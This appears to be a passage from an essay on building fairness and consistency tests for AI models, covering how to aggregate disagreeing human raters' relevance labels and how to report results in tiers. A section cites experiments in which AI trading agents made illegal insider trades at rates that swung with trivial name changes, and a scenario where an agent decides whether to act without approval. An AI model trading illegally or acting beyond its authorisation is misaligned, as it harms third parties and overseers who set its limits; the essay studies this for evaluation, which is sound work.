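Suppose nine raters consider the edit that gives the burglar years in foster care. Six call it irrelevant and three call it relevant. A model changes the burglar's sentence after the edit. Under majority vote the penalty is 1, and under a soft label it is 6/9, or 0.67. Dorner and colleagues use majority votes but mention an alternative that requires equal treatment whenever at least one rater demands it. The penalty under that rule is also 1. If the tester uses only pairs on which all nine raters agree, the tester drops this one and the penalty is 0.

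| Raters who call the edit irrelevant | Majority vote | Soft label | Any rater | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |

None of these rules penalizes a model for keeping its answer when a feature changes, because a rater who calls the feature relevant allows the answer to change but doesn't require it.

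Under majority vote, a 5–4 split produces the same penalty as a unanimous panel, and if one of the five changes their mind, the penalty drops from 1 to 0. The result also doesn't record who dissented.

### What each rule assumes about mistakes

All the rules except the soft label set a threshold. Let p be the share of raters who call an edit irrelevant, and suppose that p is also the probability that they are right. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Testing the pair has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and dropping it has an expected cost of pM. The tester should therefore use the pair when

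p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which amounts to a majority vote. If a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls below 1/9, and one rater in nine is enough. Requiring all nine makes sense only if a false alarm is more than eight times as bad as a miss. The share of raters is seldom a true probability, but the calculation shows how much worse one error must be than the other to justify either extreme.

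Both extremes are also sensitive to labeling mistakes. If each rater accidentally mislabels 5% of edits, an edit that all nine consider relevant has a 37% chance of getting at least one "irrelevant" label. The same arithmetic makes unanimity rare. If each of Dorner's nine workers had an independent 86% chance of calling for equal treatment, roughly the observed rate for simple word swaps, all nine would have done so on only about a quarter of the pairs, although the majority called for equal treatment on nearly all of them.

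### An outvoted group

Suppose an edit moves the burglar's home to a poor district, and 12 of 100 raters live there. Nine of those 12 call the address irrelevant, as do 30 of the other 88. That makes 39 of 100, so the majority vote labels the address relevant. If a model is harsher on people from the district, the test won't count that as a failure, even though three-quarters of the raters who live there said the address shouldn't matter.

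A soft label gives a penalty of 0.39, but that figure would be the same if the 39 objectors were scattered evenly across the city. Giving residents and non-residents equal weight raises it to (0.75 + 0.34) / 2, or about 0.55, which makes the address irrelevant. The tester then has to defend the weighting. Residents can say they are the ones who would get the longer sentences, but shopkeepers who have had break-ins might claim extra weight too.

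### The case for keeping every answer

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that researchers should stop treating such splits as noise. She defined human label variation as plausible variation in labels, excluding errors such as slips of attention. It may arise because a text is ambiguous, people hold different views or several answers are correct. She urged researchers to publish each annotator's labels, and noted that most papers on learning from disagreement still scored their methods against a single "gold" answer.

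Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all be right. "Variation" suits judgments about irony better than judgments about relevance, because two readers can each have a fair reading of a joke, but a court cannot both consider a burglar's childhood and ignore it.

A year earlier, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran pointed out in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that majority labels can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. If different people label two similar texts, the majority may find a phrase hateful in one and harmless in the other. The same could happen to relevance labels if one panel judges whether the burglar's childhood matters and a different panel judges whether a shoplifter's does.

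Their solution was a model that predicts each annotator's answer separately. One shared network converts each text into numbers, and each annotator has a small output layer that learns only from the texts that person labelled. The model then takes a majority vote over its predicted answers. On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, it matched the annotators' majority slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3 out of 100. On a larger set of Reddit comments, it did better for only two of six emotions. Its clearer benefit was in showing where annotators would disagree. For hate speech and nearly all the emotion tests, the spread of its predictions indicated this better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty.

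Neither Plank's proposal nor this model settles whose answers should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) require the designer to specify this. They object that a plain distribution, such as "40% say toxic", doesn't show who disagrees or why. In their system, the designer specifies what kind of person should fill each of a jury's twelve seats. A model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would judge a new comment. The system then draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

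In one study, online moderators designed juries to judge toxic comments. The 16 juries analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators. The juries' decisions differed from an ordinary classifier's about 14% of the time, mostly on comments that already divided people.

Gordon and colleagues recognise that a designer can also choose jurors to get a desired result, and that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that people can challenge it. Using these juries for relevance labels raises another problem, because a model predicts the jurors' votes. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, predictions for the moderators' chosen jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, and a score of 1 was enough to count as toxic. A tester who relied on predicted jurors would again be using a model to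 supply the labels. For a few hundred edits, it would be safer to recruit real people as jurors.

### Predicting disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare these methods in a recurring competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions of the soft label for each text, the answers of individual annotators, or both. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, inference between sentences, and paraphrase.

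The paraphrase data is evidence that paraphrase edits need judgment. Four annotators rated whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" meant the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4.

The three best teams overall built their soft labels from predictions about individuals. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers. But predicting individuals remains hard. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only the winning team did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer, with an error rate of 29% against 32%. All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well the systems would predict a new annotator's answers.

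The winning system gained a lot from annotators' past answers and almost nothing from their demographic details, although nationality and ethnicity helped one smaller model. If a designer picks a jury by age and gender, its members may therefore not hold the views the designer expects. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how much they agree with each other, which finds shared views that demographic categories would miss.

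Recent work also suggests that much of the disagreement is real. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of an item from the habits of the person labelling it. In its case study, the disagreement reflected annotators' stable tendencies, and certain pairs of people consistently agreed or disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 language models differed from people, and from each other, mainly on texts that also divided people. This supports the earlier advice to have people examine the edits on which models disagree. It would be premature to replace the raters with models, because studies cited in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the spread of models' answers only partly matches the spread of people's answers.

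### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Courts have long recorded disagreement. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the judges' votes in about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Counting each article of the Convention separately gave 17,604 decisions, of which about 7% were split. In the seven-judge chambers, around 60% of the split decisions had a single dissenter.

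The researchers then asked whether a classifier's confidence matched the split in the judges' votes. If six of seven judges find a violation and the classifier gives a violation a probability of 99%, the gap is 13 percentage points. They tried training on soft labels made from the votes. Separately, they tried temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence by one fixed factor and here lowered it for every prediction.

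| Method | Average gap, unanimous cases | Average gap, split cases | F1, split cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| Soft labels | 24.7 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 37.2 | 28.3 | 53.7 |

Soft labels hardly reduced the gap, and the classifier's F1 on split cases fell. Temperature scaling reduced the gap on split cases, but only by also lowering the model's confidence on unanimous ones. These results are only weak evidence against soft labels in general, because unanimous decisions dominated the training data and the test set had only 112 split decisions. They do show that recording votes is not enough for a model to learn where judges disagree.

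The judges voted on whether there was a violation, not on which features were relevant, though some of the splits may come from disputes about relevance. For instance, judges disagreed more when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, a concept the Convention doesn't define. Xu and colleagues report this as a clear effect (p = 0.006), but their test statistic of 1.89 would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.06, so I would treat the result as weak evidence.

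The Court's own practice may be more useful to a tester than the classifier. Its majority decides the case, and dissenting judges can publish their reasons. A tester can likewise decide a result by majority vote and publish the split beside it.

### Why a soft label is not enough

A court system choosing a model needs to know whether the model passed, and an average of soft penalties can hide what went wrong. Suppose one model changes its answer on two edits that all nine raters called irrelevant, and another changes its answer on six edits that only three of the nine called irrelevant. Both have a total penalty of 2. But all nine raters would count the first model's two changes as errors, while most would accept each of the second model's six. The tester should report flip rates separately for unanimous, lopsided and close votes.

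Soft labels can also dilute a claim to equal treatment. If a group makes up 2% of the panel and only its members object to a feature, a model that uses the feature against them gets a penalty of 0.02. People who consider equal treatment a right would say its force doesn't depend on how many others recognise it. Letting any rater trigger the test would protect the group, but would give the same power to a careless rater or a bot.

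A better compromise is to use the pair whenever a majority of any directly affected group demands equal treatment. In the example of the poor district, this rule would catch the harsher sentences. But twelve residents are too few to rely on, so the tester would have to recruit more. The tester would also have to decide in advance which groups count as affected.

### Telling error from real difference

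Some disagreement should be resolved before it is recorded. Fuller information about the allegations might have helped RAVE's two lawyers agree, and data might settle some of the factual disputes in the COMPAS survey. Plank herself says that separating errors from meaningful variation is an important open challenge.

Repeat ratings can reveal slips. Suppose raters who see an edit twice give the same answer 90% of the time. If their slips are random, two raters with identical views would disagree on 10% of edits. If they in fact disagree on 30%, their underlying views must differ on about a quarter of the edits, since

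0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

The few available measurements suggest that people are more consistent with themselves than with others. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated some images again after five months. Their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.79, compared with 0.68 between different annotators on one version of the task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar pairs of AI responses were. Agreement between people was low on two of three questions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 and 0.37), yet when people rated a pair again, their ratings never changed by more than one point on a five-point scale, though there were only 24 repeats per question. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) repeated whole rounds of rating. On one dataset, agreement was low in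 every round, so one bad batch of raters is an unlikely explanation.

A rater who misunderstands the law will give the same wrong answer every time, so the tester also needs the rater's reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for whether one sentence follows from another, and explained each label. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who wrote it. They did not have to agree on a final answer. If an annotator no longer finds their own explanation convincing, the label was probably a mistake. A label should be kept if its explanation persuades other annotators, even if they chose a different one.

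An adjudicator can review the labels that remain in doubt, but should overrule a rater only on grounds that others can check, such as a misread sentence or a mistake about the law. Otherwise the adjudicator may delete opinions by calling them errors. Suppose one of the six raters who called the burglar's childhood irrelevant says that judges may never consider it. A lawyer can show that this is wrong for a US federal court, and the rater may then switch sides, which would make the vote 5–4. If the other eight disagree about whether a hard childhood lessens blame, the adjudicator has nothing to correct, and the tester should publish the 5–4 split with the original votes.

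## Testing only the features on which all sources agree

A tester can leave out a disputed edit instead of publishing a 5–4 split. A unanimity rule keeps an edit in the test only if it is irrelevant according to the public, the experts, the law and the main moral theories. In the burglary case, the tester would keep the paraphrase but drop the edit about a childhood in foster care. Ethnicity is harder, because Canadian law allows a lighter sentence for an Aboriginal offender. The tester can still count a harsher sentence for the minority defendant as a fault, since none of the sources supports it.

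Suppose a tester has 1,000 possible edits, half of them truly irrelevant, and each source labels 80% of edits correctly. With one source, the tester keeps 400 irrelevant edits and mistakenly keeps 100 relevant ones, so e, the share of kept edits that are wrongly labeled, is 20%. With four sources that make mistakes independently, the tester keeps only the edits that all four label irrelevant. These include 0.8⁴ × 500 ≈ 205 irrelevant edits and 0.2⁴ × 500 = 0.8 relevant ones, so e falls to 0.4%. With the earlier illustrative values of f and r, the observed flip rate drops from 17.6% to 2.3%, close to the true rate of 2%. However, the test also loses nearly half of its 400 good edits.

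### Agreement without a shared theory

John Rawls once expected the citizens of a just society to share a moral theory. By the 1980s he thought that free people would always hold different reasonable ones, and in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) he looked for agreement that didn't depend on a shared theory. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics who accept his principles of justice because of their natural law tradition, while secular humanists accept much the same ones for other reasons. Similarly, a utilitarian ignores the drowning hiker's nationality because the loss is the same whatever it is, and a Kantian ignores it because everyone has the same dignity.

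Rawls wanted more than a "mere modus vivendi", a settlement that rests on self-interest and lasts only while circumstances favour it. A list of agreed edits could be such a settlement. If developers accept the list only because their current models pass, they will have a reason to reject it when a new model fails.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks for less agreement than Rawls. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage in which John Stuart Mill says that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

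In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguishes agreement on abstract principles, such as equality under the law, from agreement on particular practices. The Americans who voted on a constitution for Claude agreed on abstract principles, and their equality principle fully settled only one of the four burglary edits. A unanimity rule requires agreement on particular edits, which people can reach even if they disagree about what equality means.

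### What the rule costs

Software testers face a similar choice between soundness, where every violation is a real bug, and completeness, where the test finds all the bugs. Fluri and colleagues say that they favour soundness by preferring rules that always hold. One violation is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but for most rules it is hard to prove that a model is consistent. Failing a narrow test therefore reveals a real fault, but a model can pass and still have many faults that the test doesn't cover.

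The COMPAS survey gives a rough idea of how much coverage is lost under the rule. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues mention majorities of one half and two thirds in describing the answers. The full counts below are newly calculated from the published answers of their 196 MTurk respondents and include a stricter threshold of 90%.

| Agreement required | Unfair to use | Fair to use |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 2: current charges, own criminal history |
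| Two thirds | 3: education and school behaviour, social life, criminal history of family and friends | 3: the two above and substance abuse |
| More than half | 5: the three above, neighbourhood safety and criminal attitudes | 4: the three above and stability of job and housing |

At a 90% threshold, respondents agree on only two features, and nearly all of them want the program to use both, so the tester gets no invariance edits. Even at two thirds, the criminal history of family and friends qualifies by only one or two respondents. The census-matched respondents agreed less with each other, so they would probably not produce a longer list. Requiring the other sources to agree with the public can only shorten the list of edits.

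Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law codifies a broad consensus against using race and gender, and suggest that opinion about features like school grades may still be developing. A unanimity rule would therefore keep tests that change a person's name or ethnicity but drop tests that change a defendant's friends or neighbourhood.

### What a narrow test can still find

Models fail many tests that hardly anyone would dispute. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes an experiment in which an AI agent that trades shares has a chance to profit from insider information. The researchers made nine classes of edit to the scenario: changes to the names of the AI, its manager, the company and the stock, the formatting, the names of the agent's tools and the wording, plus two combinations of these changes. They ran each version 300 times on each of seven models.

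Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 0% of runs with some company names and in 88.7% with others. For three other models, the highest and lowest rates differed by 49 to 71 percentage points. Repeating an identical set of 300 runs changed the rate by only 3 to 10 points, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. The remaining three models never traded illegally in 27,000 trials, perhaps because they had learned in training to recognise a published scenario.

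The main experiment tested nine models, most of them newer, on new scenarios, with five paraphrases of each scenario and 100 runs of each version. In one scenario, an agent monitoring a chemical leak must decide whether to intervene without approval. For every model, paraphrasing alone changed the rate of a particular action by at least 46 percentage points in at least one scenario. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest gap was 99 points. An independent audit of the paraphrases would strengthen this result, but the paraphrases would have to differ greatly in moral content to justify such large gaps.

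Shaw and colleagues found smaller but still worrying effects with their emotional distractors. They used 30 short stories and 30 images, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 points when the choice that followed was easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

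Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability for this model, so part of the drop came from adding any story. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points for any model tested. Images had much weaker effects, and many of the effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

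Shaw and colleagues concede that moral irrelevance is subjective and that they cannot guarantee it for every purpose. In the hit-and-run case, the unpleasant story is about the person who must decide whether to help. Someone might judge that person slightly less harshly for having had a bad day, though surely a bad day would not excuse leaving an injured stranger in the road.

### Are viewpoint and persuasion edits as harmless?

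Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared edits, some of which are easier to call relevant than others. They took 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven edited versions of each post. Four older models then classified who was to blame as the narrator, the other party, both, neither or more information needed, producing 129,156 judgments.

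| Edit | Example | Changed verdicts | Why someone might call it relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adds that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% | Usually no reason |
| Persuasion | Adds "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% | Other people's reactions can be evidence |
| Viewpoint | The narrator becomes "the main person" | 24.3% | The rewrite can make someone seem more or less responsible |

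Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface changes as mostly noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of the original posts. That comparison probably understates the effect, because the 8.3% is the share of posts on which three runs were not all the same, whereas the 7.5% for surface changes compares one run with the majority of three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, an extra run differs from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree with each other. The comparable noise would then be about 3% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably did change some verdicts.

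Two reviewers audited 100 of the edited posts. Both thought that every edit preserved the core conflict, and 94 posts passed overall. But one reviewer saw unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. The published agreement of 75% implies that they flagged only one post in common, about as many as expected by chance. The audit supports the claim that the edits preserved the main conflict, but it doesn't reliably identify the edits that changed something smaller. Even a surface edit can remove useful facts, as when one deleted the narrator's age, height and weight from a discussion of body image.

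Persuasion edits are more disputable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to added evidence. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" provides evidence comparable to the burglar's prior conviction. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the models blamed them slightly more often (by 1.9 points). That change is defensible if a lack of remorse counts against someone.

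The researchers acknowledge that the viewpoint edits can change how intentional an action seems or how close two people seem. The models also had to say who was the "asshole" in the original posts, but who was at fault or in the wrong in the rewritten ones. A person can make an innocent mistake and be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the 24.3% may come from the new question. A tester could separate the two effects by asking the same question about both versions.

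The same study includes a less disputable test, which changes only the procedure and leaves the post unedited. Across 100 posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the models' verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate field that developers use to direct a model, changed 22.5%. The location of the instructions has no bearing on who is to blame in the conflict. A tester who made only changes of this kind would still find a serious problem.

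### What unanimity can get wrong

All the sources may share a mistake. In 1873 the US Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law because she was a woman. Kant had classed all women as citizens who should not vote. A tester who consulted the law and the philosophers of that period would have dropped any edit that changed a man into a woman, and the test would have missed discrimination against women. Mill had argued for women's equality in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), but his support could not have kept the edit in the test, because every source had to agree. The tester would also have dropped edits to race wherever the law or respected experts defended racial hierarchy.

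Sources can also agree that something is irrelevant when it matters a great deal. Until 1991, English law generally treated a wife's refusal as irrelevant to whether her husband had raped her. If the other sources had agreed, the test would have marked a model wrong if its answer depended on whether she consented.

Shared mistakes are more likely because the sources influence each other. Legislators respond to voters, lawyers study statutes, and survey respondents grew up under those laws. If all four sources share a mistake on 5% of the relevant edits in the earlier set of 1,000, while each source still gets 20% wrong in total, the tester keeps about 25 relevant edits by mistake instead of fewer than one. The error rate e rises from 0.4% to 11%, and the observed flip rate from 2.3% to 10.6%. Adding a fifth source that shares the mistake would not remove those edits.

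Critics can also object that the rule discards the edits people most need. Few judges are likely to give a burglar a longer sentence because of his hair colour, but many might respond to his childhood or his home address. When the tester applied four moral theories to five edits in the flood case, nationality was the only feature that was irrelevant under all four. Each added source can veto more edits, so the test covers less as the tester consults more sources. A developer could advertise a perfect score on a test that leaves out a defendant's friends and neighbourhood.

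### Reporting results in tiers

The tester can answer much of this objection by also running the disputed edits and reporting them separately. If the model changes its answer after an agreed edit, that counts as a failure. For disputed edits, the tester reports how often the model changed its answer and how the sources divided, without calling the change right or wrong. Fluri and colleagues mention a similar option from software testing, in which testers use looser rules to find more possible bugs and a person then checks the results.

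Here are invented results for two models on the burglary case. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the sentence changed, except in the ethnicity row, which counts only pairs in which the Black defendant received the harsher sentence.

| Edit | What the sources say | Model A | Model B | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Irrelevant | 2% | 2% | Failures |
| Ethnicity | No reason for a harsher sentence | 1% | 1% | Failures |
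| Friends' arrests | Disputed | 5% | 60% | Rate and split, no verdict |
| Childhood in foster care | Disputed | 50% | 5% | Rate and split, no verdict |
| More serious current charge | Relevant | 90% | 90% | Failure if the sentence gets lighter |

The models are equally good if judged only on the agreed edits. The disputed rows show that Model B often responds to the arrests of a defendant's friends and Model A often responds to his childhood. A court would surely want to know this before choosing between them. The last row uses a feature that nearly everyone considers relevant. It shows whether a model responds in the wrong direction, and a change rate near zero would show that a model gives everybody the same sentence.

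Tiers also make it easier to correct past omissions. Berg (2019) argues in *Incomplete Ideal Theory* that societies can use incompletely theorised agreements to make progress over time. A tester can similarly start with a short list of agreed edits and add to it as opinion changes. If the tester has already recorded how models respond to a disputed edit, nobody has to repeat the experiment once the sources agree. In 1873, a test with tiers would at least have recorded unequal treatment of women, though not as a failure. Tiers don't help with an edit that nobody thought to try, or with one that every source wrongly considers irrelevant.

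The tester still has to choose the sources and decide how much agreement is enough. If a model fails on an edit that the sources agree should not matter, its developer has an incentive to find another source under which the feature is relevant. Adding that source would move the edit into the disputed tier, and the failure would no longer count. The tester should therefore fix the sources and the threshold before running any model, and publish each source's position on every edit.
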